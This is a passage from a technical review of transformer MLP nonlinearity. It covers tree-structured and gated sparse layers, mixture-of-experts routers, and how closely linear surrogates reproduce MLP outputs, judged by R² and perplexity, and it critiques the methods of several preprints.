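Sparsity is also a poor measure of how nonlinear a layer is. A layer made only of the ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) pairs described earlier computes the identity function, which is linear, even though at least half of its neurons are off for every token and a program could skip them without changing the output. A bilinear layer, by contrast, can be strongly nonlinear with every neuron active.

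Sparse activity is evidence that a layer can use only some of its neurons for each token, but it doesn't show that tokens divide into those the layer processes almost linearly and those it processes very nonlinearly. Liu and colleagues' perfect choice of neurons keeps the same number for every token, so it couldn't reveal such a division. Testing for one requires choosing between the full layer and its linear surrogate for each token, rather than choosing among neurons.

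### Neurons arranged in trees

Some layers have the selection built in before training starts. Sedghi, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale*, replaced the MLPs of GPT-style models with sets of binary trees in which every node is a GELU neuron. For each token, the program works through every tree as follows:

1. It starts at the top neuron and computes the pre-activation z.
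2. It adds GELU(z) times that neuron's output vector to the layer's output.
3. It moves to the left child if z is negative and to the right child otherwise.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches the bottom.

A tree of depth 6 has 127 neurons, and the program visits 7 of them, so about 94% don't have to run. Unlike in an ordinary layer, a neuron's pre-activation is also designed to determine which neurons run next.

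Training doesn't optimize the left-or-right choices directly. The gradient calculation treats each choice as a constant, so a neuron's branching condition changes only as a side effect of adjusting what the neuron adds to the output.

The table shows the results for models trained from scratch.

| Model | Neurons skipped | Perplexity | Increase over dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M parameters, dense | 0% | 23.78 | – |
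| 125M, depth 3 | about 75% | 25.91 | 9% |
| 125M, depth 5 | about 90% | 27.66 | 16% |
| 125M, depth 7 | about 97% | 29.37 | 24% |
| 1.3B parameters, dense | 0% | 15.83 | – |
| 1.3B, depth 4 | about 83% | 16.61 | 5% |
| 1.3B, depth 6 | about 94% | 17.57 | 11% |

Sedghi and colleagues write that their models "match dense baselines", which seems too generous for the deeper trees. On seven commonsense tests, the 1.3-billion-parameter models averaged 43.1% with dense layers, 43.0% with trees of depth 4 and 40.6% with trees of depth 6. They also point to gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, but the best score was 26.7%, and guessing gives 25%. The fairer comparison is with equally sparse mixture-of-experts layers. In the 125-million-parameter models, the mixture-of-experts layers reached 25.83, 26.70 and 29.31, so the trees did about as well except in the middle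 case.

On one A100 graphics processor, a depth-6 layer ran in 0.35 milliseconds, compared with 3.03 for the dense layer. But the large training runs used a different implementation, which computes every neuron and multiplies the unvisited ones by zero. Its output is the same, so the reported perplexities are still valid, but those models were conditional only in the looser sense. The paper presents the speed results as "theoretical and simulated potential".

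The trained trees also underused their branches. The leftmost path took more than half of all visits, whereas an even spread over the 32 paths of a depth-5 tree would give it about 3%. Sedghi and colleagues attribute this to GELU's weak gradients for negative inputs. When they applied GELU after summing the neurons, the visits evened out but perplexity got worse. They could also remove up to 40% of the neurons from depth-7 layers after training without much damage, so part of what looks like routing had become a smaller fixed network.

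### Linear neurons behind a selector

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, took the activation function out altogether. Each expert in his layer is a single linear neuron, and a separate gating network picks which ones to use:

y = Σ g_i · (w_i · x) · v_i (summed over the selected neurons)

As before, w_i and v_i are neuron i's input and output weights, and g_i is its score from the gating network. The layer has 16 parallel channels, and each selects the 8 neurons with the highest scores.

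Scoring every neuron separately would take too much computation, so the gating network computes two short lists of scores and assigns each neuron one entry from each list. For a channel with 10,000 neurons, two lists of 100 are enough. With channels of that size, the layer has 160,000 neurons and runs 128 of them (0.08%) for each token.

Schug compared this layer with a GELU MLP, SwiGLU, a mixture of 16 large experts and PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts. He trained models of up to 4 billion parameters at four computation budgets, giving every design the same budget in each comparison. He reports that the layer's perplexity was competitive at every budget. Even the largest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, is small. The dense 1.3-billion-parameter model that Sedghi and colleagues trained took about 2 × 10²⁰, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Schug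 warns that equal operation counts don't mean equal training times, because current hardware favors dense computation.

Surprisingly, adding an activation function made perplexity worse. At the largest budget, the layer reached a perplexity of 18.19 with linear neurons, 20.64 with Swish, 20.84 with GELU and 21.09 with ReLU. Schug takes this to suggest that selection alone provides enough nonlinearity.

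Besides selecting neurons, the formula multiplies each score g_i, a linear function of x, by another linear function of x. The output is therefore quadratic in x, as in a bilinear layer, even if the same 128 neurons stay selected. Schug is right that the layer is linear once the gating weights are fixed, but so is SwiGLU when Golden freezes its gates. Bilinear layers perform about as well as SwiGLU without selecting anything, so multiplication may explain part of Schug's result. Setting every selected score to 1 would separate the effects of selection and multiplication, but his ablations don't include that test.

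The design lets researchers change the gating while leaving the rest of the input unchanged, which is the kind of intervention needed to test the strongest gating claim. In a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories, Schug ran prompts such as "The turtle was" and replaced the gating weights with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction only moderately toward the other noun's adjective. The swap had more effect at the noun than at the last word before the prediction. Gating weights also formed clusters for names, pronouns and punctuation, so they carry information about the text.

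An ordinary MLP has no separate gating network whose output could be swapped. Schug's layer and the trees show that training can make good use of a built-in router, but they can't show that a layer built without one has learned its own.

### A router that never learns

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, tested whether the router in a network that works well has learned something useful. They used one-layer transformers small enough to train on a laptop. The models learned to add 7 to a three-digit number, to add two numbers modulo 113, or to count how often each symbol occurs in a list of ten. For each task, they compared models with a dense feed-forward layer, a GLU, a mixture of four experts and a mixture of four GLU experts, all with nearly equal parameter counts. The mixtures ran one expert per token.

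After training, they zeroed the feed-forward output and measured how much accuracy survived. High accuracy means that attention has taken over work that the feed-forward layer would otherwise do. These are the results for adding 7, where every version scored 100% before the removal:

| Feed-forward layer | Accuracy after removing it |
|---|---|
| Dense | 11.9% |
| Dense, as narrow as one expert | 23.7% |
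| Four experts, learned router | 44.3% |
| Four experts, frozen random router | 49.1% |
| Four experts, two per token | 18.7% |

The figure is 12 percentage points higher for the narrow layer than for the dense one, so part of the shift comes from giving each token fewer neurons. Splitting the neurons among experts adds another 21 points. Learning the router has no detectable effect, but with only five runs per version and standard deviations of 9.5 and 12.5 points, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

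The frozen router's weights are random but fixed, so it always sends the same vector to the same expert, and the rest of the network can adapt to that division. Some of the benefit that people attribute to a router's learned choices may come from having any stable division at all.

The result concerns how work is divided between attention and the feed-forward layer, and routing can still matter. On addition modulo 113, all five models with a learned router reached 99% test accuracy within about 10,000 passes through the training data. With frozen routers, four of five did so after roughly 25,000 to 40,000 passes, and the fifth was still at chance. Dropout sped up learning more than the experts did, so even this advantage isn't specific to routing.

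The effect also depended on the task. On addition modulo 113, accuracy after removing the feed-forward layer was 7.5% for the model with experts and 1.3% for the model with a dense layer. On counting, the two were almost equal, at 12.0% and 11.5%.

The patterns the routers learned are more relevant to whether tokens fall into kinds. Adding 7 to a number requires one of three operations on each digit: adding 7, adding 1 for a carry, or copying. In one run with GLU experts, a single expert received 88% of the digits that needed 7 added. Across runs, removing the expert that handled most of these digits lowered accuracy by 38 points on them but by only 6 points on digits that needed a carry. Specialization varied greatly between runs. On addition modulo 113, which has no such cases, routing showed no relation to the structure of the input. These results are consistent with the idea that a router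 finds distinct cases when the task contains them, but two toy tasks are weak evidence.

### Multiplication hides structure from single neurons

The GLU networks didn't shift work to attention, but their neurons were harder to interpret. Small transformers often solve modular addition using neurons whose activation rises and falls at a particular frequency as the correct sum goes from 0 to 112. Smithline and Mascioli found that a neuron's strongest frequency accounted for an average of 34% of its variation in dense layers and 17% in GLU layers.

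A little trigonometry explains why. If the gate follows cos(3t) and the signal follows cos(5t), their product is

cos(3t) · cos(5t) = ½ cos(2t) + ½ cos(8t)

Each factor has one frequency, but their product is split equally between two other frequencies. In one GLU network analyzed, the gate scored 0.36 and the signal 0.37, but their product scored only 0.22.

Combinations of neurons still contained the information. Along the direction in which the neurons' joint activity varied most, the strongest frequency accounted for 0.49 of the variation in GLU layers, slightly more than the 0.41 in dense ones. The dense averages should be treated with some caution, because two of the five dense networks hadn't learned the task by the end of training. One of the five scored only 0.09, and excluding it would raise the single-neuron average to about 0.40 and widen the gap to the GLU layers.

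If large SwiGLU models behave similarly, a program could still skip neurons in them, because skipping only requires identifying the ones with small outputs. But researchers would learn less about the computation from a list of the active neurons than they would in GPT-2, and they could miss a condition that is spread over many neurons if they looked for it in a single one.

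## How close trained layers are to linear maps

If a layer processes most tokens almost linearly, a single linear map should come close to its output for those tokens. In 2026, two researchers, each in a single-author preprint, measured how well the linear surrogate does this in GPT-2, Pythia and small Llama-style models. The largest model either tested has 2.8 billion parameters.

### Fitting the surrogate

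To fit a surrogate, a researcher runs text through the model and records two vectors for each token, the x that enters the MLP and the y that leaves it. Least squares then finds the W and b that minimize the total of |Wx + b − y|² over all the tokens. This problem has an exact solution:

W = C_yx · C_xx⁻¹

b = mean(y) − W · mean(x)

C_xx is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how their entries vary together, and C_yx holds the covariances between outputs and inputs.

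For a single ReLU neuron with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the covariance of input and output is 1/6 and the variance of the input is 1/3, so W is 0.5. The bias b equals the mean output, 0.25. The surrogate 0.5x + 0.25 has an R² of 0.8, even though the neuron is a perfect gate that stays closed for half of its inputs. The surrogate's slope is also wrong on both sides of zero, since the neuron's slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones.

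For a whole layer, linear R² pools all the output entries:

R² = 1 − Σ |y − Wx − b|² / Σ |y − mean(y)|²

Entries with larger variance therefore count for more. The other measure is the rise in perplexity when the surrogate replaces the MLP.

In GPT-2 Small, the surrogate has 769 unknowns for each output entry (768 weights and a constant), so with 769 tokens or fewer it can usually reproduce the recorded outputs exactly, whatever the layer computes. A meaningful fit needs many more tokens than that, and it needs to be tested on tokens not used in the fit.

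### An early score of 0.99

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) compared the residual stream after one transformer layer with the stream after the next. The best linear map from one to the other explained about 99% of the variance in models from several families, including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM.

Much of this score comes from the residual stream, because the vector after a layer is mostly a copy of the vector before it. If the update each layer adds were a tenth as long as the stream and completely unpredictable from it, a map that just copies its input would still score 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the updates were small compared with the stream, and that linearity fell considerably when they subtracted the earlier vector and scored only the update. Even the lower score doesn't describe the MLP alone, because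 the update includes what attention adds.

The same paper reports that fine-tuning raised the score for the updates in all seven models tested, on each of four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.38. Since fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture, a layer's linearity must depend at least partly on what the model has learned.

The score is computed on the same data used to fit the linear map, which is a serious problem with small samples. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied it to two models that process images as well as text, both built on Mistral-7B, and reported almost perfect linearity. The text sample had 1,563 tokens, each represented by a vector with 4,096 entries. A linear map can fit nearly any set of outputs when there are fewer tokens than entries, so the text score would have been close to 1 whether or not the layers were close to linear. The image score is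 more informative because it comes from 21,964 tokens, but it also includes the copied stream.

### Twelve layers in three models

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, avoided both problems by measuring the MLP's own output and testing on held-out tokens. He recorded about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at each layer and held out a fifth of them. The three models he tested all have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160m use GELU, while llama-160m uses SwiGLU.

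| Layer | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 Small is most linear near the start and least linear from layer 5 to layer 9. Pythia-160m is least linear at layer 1 and becomes steadily more linear over its second half. The two models have the same width, depth and activation function, so none of these can explain the difference.

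Whipp concludes that linearity is "learned, not architectural", but this comparison can't establish that because Pythia also runs attention and MLP in parallel, handles positions differently and was trained on different text. Balogh found a similar gap between the two families and thinks the parallel design is the likely cause, but that is also untested. Training one architecture several times, changing only the random starting point, would show how much the starting point alone affects the profile.

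Whipp also shows that training the linear map for too few steps can make a layer look much more nonlinear than it is. For GPT-2's layer 1, the exact solution has an R² of 0.95, but a map trained by gradient descent had reached only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps and needed about 50,000 to converge. The input varies far more in some directions than in others, by a factor of about 30 million at the extremes, and gradient descent makes very slow progress along the directions with little variation.

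The profiles changed little on other kinds of text. Whipp repeated the measurements on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and each model's scores correlated with its Wikipedia scores at 0.95 or higher. The average shift was 0.03 to 0.07, although one layer's score moved by about 0.20.

Individual values are less certain than their error bars suggest. In a test that divided the Wikipedia sample into five parts, the standard deviation between parts averaged only 0.024. But GPT-2's layer 10 scores 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 in a run with about 30,000 tokens, and 0.434 ± 0.062 in the five-part test. Whipp attributes the gap between 0.67 and 0.74 to sampling but does not explain the 0.434. The contrast between layers 2 and 8 is far too large to be affected by this uncertainty, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two layers may not reflect a real difference in linearity.

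### Linear in one direction or in hundreds

A high R² can come from a very small part of a layer's output. If a linear map perfectly predicts one output entry with variance 9,900 but can't predict any of the other hundred, which have variance 1 each, the pooled R² is still 0.99.

To detect this, Whipp calculated R² separately for each output entry and took the median. He also measured the effective rank, the number of independent output directions required to reach 90% of the surrogate's full R².

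| Layer | Linear R² | Median R² per entry | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |

Layer 2 of GPT-2 Small has the highest R² in the survey, but it is close to linear in one direction and mostly nonlinear elsewhere. Layer 0 of the same model has a much lower R² but is more linear for a typical entry. Pythia's layer 0 best fits the description "nearly linear" among the layers in this table.

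### The cost of replacing whole layers

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh fitted linear surrogates for MLPs in six models, using ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large weights) on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. He then replaced one MLP at a time with its surrogate and measured perplexity on other text.

| Model | Original perplexity | MLPs tested | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
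|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 34.8 | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 30.6 | 36 of 36 | 0.38% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 45.1 | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 117.9% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 29.5 | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 23.2 | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 31.7% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 17.7 | 32 of 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513.2% (layer 0) |

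In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 worsened performance by 1.6% to 2.5%. There is no measurement for layer 0 of that model. Balogh's introduction describes replacing the first layer as "catastrophic" without giving a figure, so the true maximum is probably higher than 12.3%. GPT-2 Large has no such exception, and replacing even its most sensitive layer worsened performance by less than a third as much as replacing the last layer of GPT-2 Medium.

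Balogh gives no error bars, and the preprint mentions both 12,000 and 50,000 tokens of evaluation text. If the change in loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of around 0.3, the standard error with 12,000 tokens would be roughly 0.3% of perplexity. By that estimate, the smallest increase in GPT-2 Large is barely distinguishable from zero, and the ranking of the layers with small increases means little, but the large increases are not in doubt.

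The 513% increase at layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B was a rise in perplexity from 17.7 to about 109. Balogh treats it as a sharp threshold in scale, because replacing layer 0 raised perplexity by only 16.9%, 9.5% and 27.1% in the three smaller Pythia models. But the sample may account for part of the increase. Pythia adds no position information to its token vectors, and its MLPs run alongside attention instead of after it. The input to the first MLP therefore depends only on which token it is, and the layer works like a table with one fixed output for each token in the vocabulary.

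Ten thousand tokens of running text contain only a few thousand distinct tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, the surrogate has 2,561 unknowns per output entry, so the fit may have had hardly more distinct examples than unknowns. Least squares tends to predict new cases worst when those two numbers are close, and the ridge penalty may have been too weak to prevent this. The surrogates for the smaller models have fewer unknowns, so they would be less affected. Fitting the same layer on a few hundred thousand tokens would show whether the threshold is real.

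### Why the two measures disagree

Some layers look almost linear by R², but replacing them with a linear surrogate raises perplexity sharply. In llama-160m, which starts at a perplexity of about 41, Whipp found that using the surrogate for layer 0 (R² of 0.96) raised perplexity by 76 points. Using the one for layer 3 (R² of 0.98) raised it by 40 points.

The opposite happened in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The surrogates for the two layers he tested had an R² of only 0.04 to 0.07, but replacing either layer raised perplexity by just 2.9 to 5.1 points from a base of 19.8. (Whipp treats these scores as a rough indication only. TinyLlama's vectors have 2,048 entries, and a least-squares fit of that size to 12,000 tokens of pure noise would score about −0.2 on new tokens, so a small sample could account for part of the low R².)

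One reason for the disagreement is that R² does not depend on how large the layer's output is. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 100 and the MLP adds a vector of length 5. A linear surrogate with an R² of 0.2 would have an error of about 4.5, which is less than 5% of the stream's length. The layer is strongly nonlinear, but replacing it may do little harm. Balogh suggests this as one explanation for the small effect of his replacements.

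His other explanation is that GELU is nearly linear over most of its range, and that small bends average out over thousands of neurons. This is less convincing, because GELU is nearly linear on each side of zero but with different slopes, and bends cancel only if they point in different directions. In the earlier approximation of x², every neuron bends the output upward, so the bends add up to a curve. Averaging also doesn't make MLPs linear in general, since the R² values in the middle of GPT-2 Small are 0.2 to 0.4.

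R² also gives more weight to output entries with high variance, but later layers may depend on entries with low variance. In layer 0 of llama-160m, adding a small bilinear term to the surrogate reduced the perplexity increase it caused from 76 points to 43, but raised R² by only 0.002.

The effect of an error also depends on its depth, since later layers can shrink or amplify it. In Pythia-160m and llama-160m, Whipp found that replacing early layers hurt performance considerably, almost regardless of their R². The effect was much smaller in GPT-2 Small, where replacing layer 0, with an R² of 0.79, worsened performance by only 2.6 points.

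A network can absorb only so much error. When Balogh replaced layers 4 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium all at once, perplexity rose by 246%, whereas twelve independent increases of 2.5% would compound to about 34%. Where replacing a single layer does little harm, that may be only because the layers around it still work normally.

Both preprints include Pythia-160M, so we can compare their measures on the same layers. Balogh reports how much replacing a layer degrades the model for three of these layers. The degradation is smallest for layer 5, at 8.6%, followed by layer 0 at 16.9% and layer 2 at 117.9%. By R², layer 0 is the most linear of the three at 0.92, followed by layer 5 at 0.74 and layer 2 at 0.66. Layer 2 is the least linear by both measures, but the order of the other two is reversed.

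The preprints also report similar perplexity increases at layer 2 but very different ones at layer 0. Balogh's percentages correspond to increases of about 53 points at layer 2 and 8 points at layer 0, while Whipp reports 56 and 52. Whipp's layer 0 figure is almost seven times as high as Balogh's. He doesn't give Pythia's original perplexity, but even if it were twice Balogh's 45.1, his increase would be 58%, compared with Balogh's 17%. They used different samples, and only Balogh used a ridge penalty. Since the first MLP in Pythia depends only on the token, both differences could matter a lot for tokens that were rare or missing in the sample.

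### Larger models

If replacing an MLP with a linear map barely worsens a model's performance, the MLP may be nearly linear, or it may contribute little. Comparing this result with the effect of deleting the MLP would distinguish the two cases, but neither preprint reports that comparison. Research on making models faster includes it, but for whole transformer layers rather than MLPs alone.

*Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) replaced parts of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 32 layers each, with fitted linear maps. It replaced either the attention part of some layers or whole layers, choosing those with the smallest expected error, and didn't retrain the models. It compared the results with a method that deletes the same number of parts. The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight reasoning and knowledge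 tests. Both models started at 70.2%.

| Part of the model | Mistral-7B, deleted | Mistral-7B, linear map | Llama-3.1-8B, deleted | Llama-3.1-8B, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in 8 layers | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Attention in 12 layers | 66.5 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| 4 whole layers | 65.5 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 67.2 |
| 8 whole layers | 56.2 | 59.4 | 40.2 | 59.3 |
| 12 whole layers | 37.3 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 50.4 |

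When Erdogan and colleagues replaced the attention in eight layers of Mistral-7B with linear maps, the model's score fell by 0.2 points. When they replaced eight whole layers, it fell by 10.8. A whole layer also includes the MLP, so most of the extra drop probably comes from replacing the MLPs, which suggests that these MLPs do more than a linear map can. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't replace MLPs alone and may have chosen different layers in the two tests. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but replaced only its attention.

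Replacing a layer with a linear map can also be little better than deleting it. Deleting four whole layers of Mistral-7B lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and replacing them with linear maps lowered it by 4.1. The replacement did relatively little damage mainly because the model could do without those layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the linear maps recovered about half of the accuracy lost by deletion.

*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) replaced several consecutive layers with one matrix. The method multiplies the output of the last MLP before the removed layers by this matrix and adds the result to the residual stream, which otherwise passes through unchanged. With 25% of Llama 2 7B removed this way and no retraining, the model kept 92.5% of its average score on ten tests when the matrix was fitted to match the direction of the output vector, and 89.9% when it was fitted by ordinary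 least squares.

That average makes the method look better than it is. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 59.4%, and on a test of Chinese idioms it fell from 41.6% to 25.2%. On another test the score was 33.0% both before and after, about what guessing among three answers would give, so that test couldn't show any damage. Shopkhoev and colleagues acknowledge that a linear map isn't enough when they remove more of the model.

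These results make it unlikely that the MLPs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are linear throughout. They don't include an R² for any single MLP, so they don't directly show whether larger models resemble GPT-2 Large, where replacing an MLP with a linear map does little harm at any layer, or the Pythia models, where the harm varies more between layers.

### What an average leaves open

The claim of token-level routing concerns how nonlinearity varies between tokens, but both measures average over tokens. A 2% increase in perplexity means the average loss rose by about 0.02. This could happen if every token's loss rose by 0.02, or if the loss rose by 0.4 on one token in twenty and stayed the same on the rest. Only the second pattern would fit the idea of a few hard cases.

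A layer can branch and still have a high R². Suppose a layer adds a large vector to the first token of each passage and nothing to the others, and one entry of its input is 1 for first tokens and 0 for the rest. An affine map can reproduce this layer perfectly, although "if this is the first token, add the vector" also describes it well. Whipp's figures for layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, where a single direction accounts for an R² of 0.996, are compatible with a layer like this, but also with one whose output varies gradually over all tokens.

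A low R² is no better as evidence for routing. For x² on inputs from −1 to 1, the best linear fit is a flat line with an R² of 0, even though the function is smooth and doesn't switch between cases. In the ReLU example, the layer is exactly linear for tokens on each side of the switch. The surrogate fits poorly because it uses one line for two linear cases, so its error doesn't identify tokens that need nonlinear processing.

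The averages limit what a routing account can claim about a particular layer. At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the linear surrogate leaves 78% of the output variance unexplained. If the surrogate were exact for 95% of tokens, the squared error on the other 5% would have to average almost 16 times the layer's output variance. This is possible if a few tokens get exceptionally large outputs. Otherwise, the surrogate can't accurately describe what the layer does to most tokens, and a defender of routing would need a different linear map, fitted only to the supposedly easy tokens.

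Razzhigaev and colleagues looked beyond the average error of the linear fit in OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In some layers, the errors had a long tail, with a few very large values. The researchers hypothesized that rare features on a few tokens trigger strongly nonlinear processing. As with Balogh's percentile groups, a long tail alone isn't evidence of two kinds of token, and large errors in a layer's output may not change the model's predictions. Comparing each token's loss under the full MLP with its loss under the surrogate would show which tokens depend on the nonlinearity.

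## Whether a router can pick the inputs that need nonlinearity

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh measured how much the prediction at each token benefits from a layer's nonlinearity. He compared the model's loss with the full MLP in place and with the linear surrogate in its place:

δ = loss with the surrogate − loss with the full MLP

This equals ln(p_full / p_surrogate), where the two p's are the probabilities that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A δ of 0.05 means that the surrogate lowered that probability by about 5%, and a δ of 0.45 means that it lowered it by about 36%. If δ is negative, the surrogate predicted the word better. (Balogh's other preprint uses the same symbol for the nonlinear residual, which is a vector.)

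He then trained a small router, which he calls a gate, to choose between the two versions of the layer:

1. He labeled tokens with a δ above the median as needing the full MLP, and the rest as not needing it.
2. He trained a logistic gate, sigmoid(u · x + c), to predict the label from the vector x that enters the MLP. In GPT-2 Medium, x has 1,024 entries, so the gate has 1,025 parameters.
3. On new text, he used the surrogate for tokens with a low gate value and the full MLP for the others.

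In GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, gates sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%. In 4 of 23 layers of the smaller model and 11 of 36 layers of the larger one, perplexity fell by up to 0.25%. Balogh estimates that gating could save about 21% of the arithmetic in GPT-2 Medium. He didn't measure running times, and he gated only one layer at a time when measuring perplexity.

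### A few tokens carry most of the cost

At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ was 0.003 and the 95th percentile was 0.45. The surrogate did about as well as the full MLP or better on half of all tokens, but on one in twenty it cut the probability of the correct token by more than a third.

The worst 5% of tokens add at least 0.05 × 0.45, or 0.0225, to the average δ. Replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 for every token raised perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, which corresponds to an average δ between 0.016 and 0.025. So these tokens account for nearly all the harm at layer 12, and possibly more than the total, which would mean the surrogate slightly improved the average prediction for the other 95%.

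δ measures how much the nonlinearity affected the prediction, which is the right quantity for saving computation but a poor guide to how the layer processed the token. If the model is already almost certain of the next word, δ will be close to zero whatever the MLP does. δ may also be small because the layer's output is too small to matter. A small δ therefore doesn't show that the layer was nearly linear for that token, although Balogh describes such tokens that way.

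The reduction in loss from using a larger MLP is a better measure of need than the loss itself. *Duo-LLM* (Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that could use a large or a small MLP in each layer. After "This can be a", the word "relationship" had a high loss with either size because so many other words could have followed. After "This is not a", the word "research" could be inferred from the context, and the larger MLPs lowered its loss, so only "research" was worth the extra computation.

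### Predicting noisy labels

The gates were poor at predicting which tokens need the full MLP, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.61. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the gate gives a higher value to a random token that needs the full MLP than to a random one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Larger gates, with up to 24,000 parameters, did no better.

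Part of the problem is that the labels split tokens at the median δ, which is 0.003. A token with a δ of 0.004 gets the same label as one with 0.45, and the opposite label from one with 0.002. According to Balogh, about 90% of MLP computations have a δ within 0.05 of zero. If so, at least four in five of the tokens labeled as needing the full MLP would lose very little without it.

Suppose a gate perfectly identified the 10% of tokens with the highest δ and ranked all the others at random. Those 10% make up a fifth of the tokens labeled as needing the MLP, and the gate would rank them above every token labeled as not needing it. It would rank the remaining four fifths above those tokens half the time. Its AUC would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, which is within the range Balogh reports. A gate with a weak signal spread over all tokens could also score 0.6, so the AUC can't show which kind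 of gate he trained.

The routing results suggest that his gates fall well short of the first kind. At layer 12, a gate that identified the 10% of tokens the surrogate handles worst could send the other 90% to the surrogate with almost no loss in performance, but his gates sent at most 56%.

δ also depends on luck. Suppose the full MLP gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.1, while the surrogate gives them 0.5 and 0.2. If the text continues with "Paris", δ is 0.18. If it continues with "Lyon", δ is −0.69. The input and both versions of the layer are the same in each case, so no gate that reads only the input could predict which δ will occur. Balogh suggests that there is an inherent ceiling on how well a router can predict the need for nonlinearity, but some of this ceiling comes from the unpredictability of text.

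Averaging δ over every possible next word, weighted by the full model's probabilities, removes the luck of which word actually came next. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, and it is never negative. Training a gate to predict this divergence, or only whether it exceeds some meaningful size, would be a fairer test of whether the need for nonlinearity can be predicted from the input.

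In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh instead used the size of the nonlinear residual, which doesn't depend on the next word. He fitted a decision tree with up to three yes-or-no questions about which of the layer's neurons were firing. It sorted tokens into those that needed the MLP and those that didn't with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for always choosing the larger group. The gain is modest, especially since the tree used neurons inside the layer whose processing it was predicting.

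### Words, context and clusters

In Balogh's tests, the token alone was a poor guide to whether nonlinearity was needed, so a router could not rely on a lookup table of tokens. His gates had at first seemed to track function words such as "the", with correlations between 0.18 and 0.62 in absolute value. But when he listed the tokens with a high average δ and measured the same tokens in other text, the correlation was 0.041 in a second sample of Wikipedia and −0.062 in LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels. For example, "Side" had an average δ of 0.42 in Wikipedia text but only 0.08 in LAMBADA. A regression on 13 features explained less than 1.3% of the variance.

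He concluded that routing by token is "a dead end", but the near-zero correlations could also come from noisy averages. If δ has a standard deviation of about 0.3, the average for a word that occurs ten times has a standard error of almost 0.1. The words at the top of such a list will mostly be those that happened to have a few extreme values, so their averages will fall in a second sample. The list failed even on more Wikipedia text, where the words appear in similar contexts, which suggests that noise played a part. Splitting one sample in half at random and correlating the two sets of averages would show how much of the failure is due to noise.

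Balogh also trained a gate using only what attention and the earlier layers had added to the token's vector, leaving out the token's own embedding (the vector it starts with). This gate did as well as the full one, so he attributes the routing signal to context. But the earlier MLPs also add information about the token itself, and that information remains when the embedding is removed. The test therefore shows that the additions are enough to match the full gate, but not that the token's identity is irrelevant.

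In a third test, he grouped the vectors entering the MLP into 20 clusters at each of layers 1, 12 and 23. No cluster was consistently linear or nonlinear. Within each cluster, the spread of δ was far larger than its average. Cluster membership predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.61, about as poorly as the gate did.

This is evidence against two large, well-separated groups of tokens, but weaker evidence against a small group, because this kind of clustering mainly picks up the directions in which the vectors vary most. Random variation in δ would also spread out the values within a cluster, even if every token in it had the same expected benefit from the MLP.

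### Routing at random

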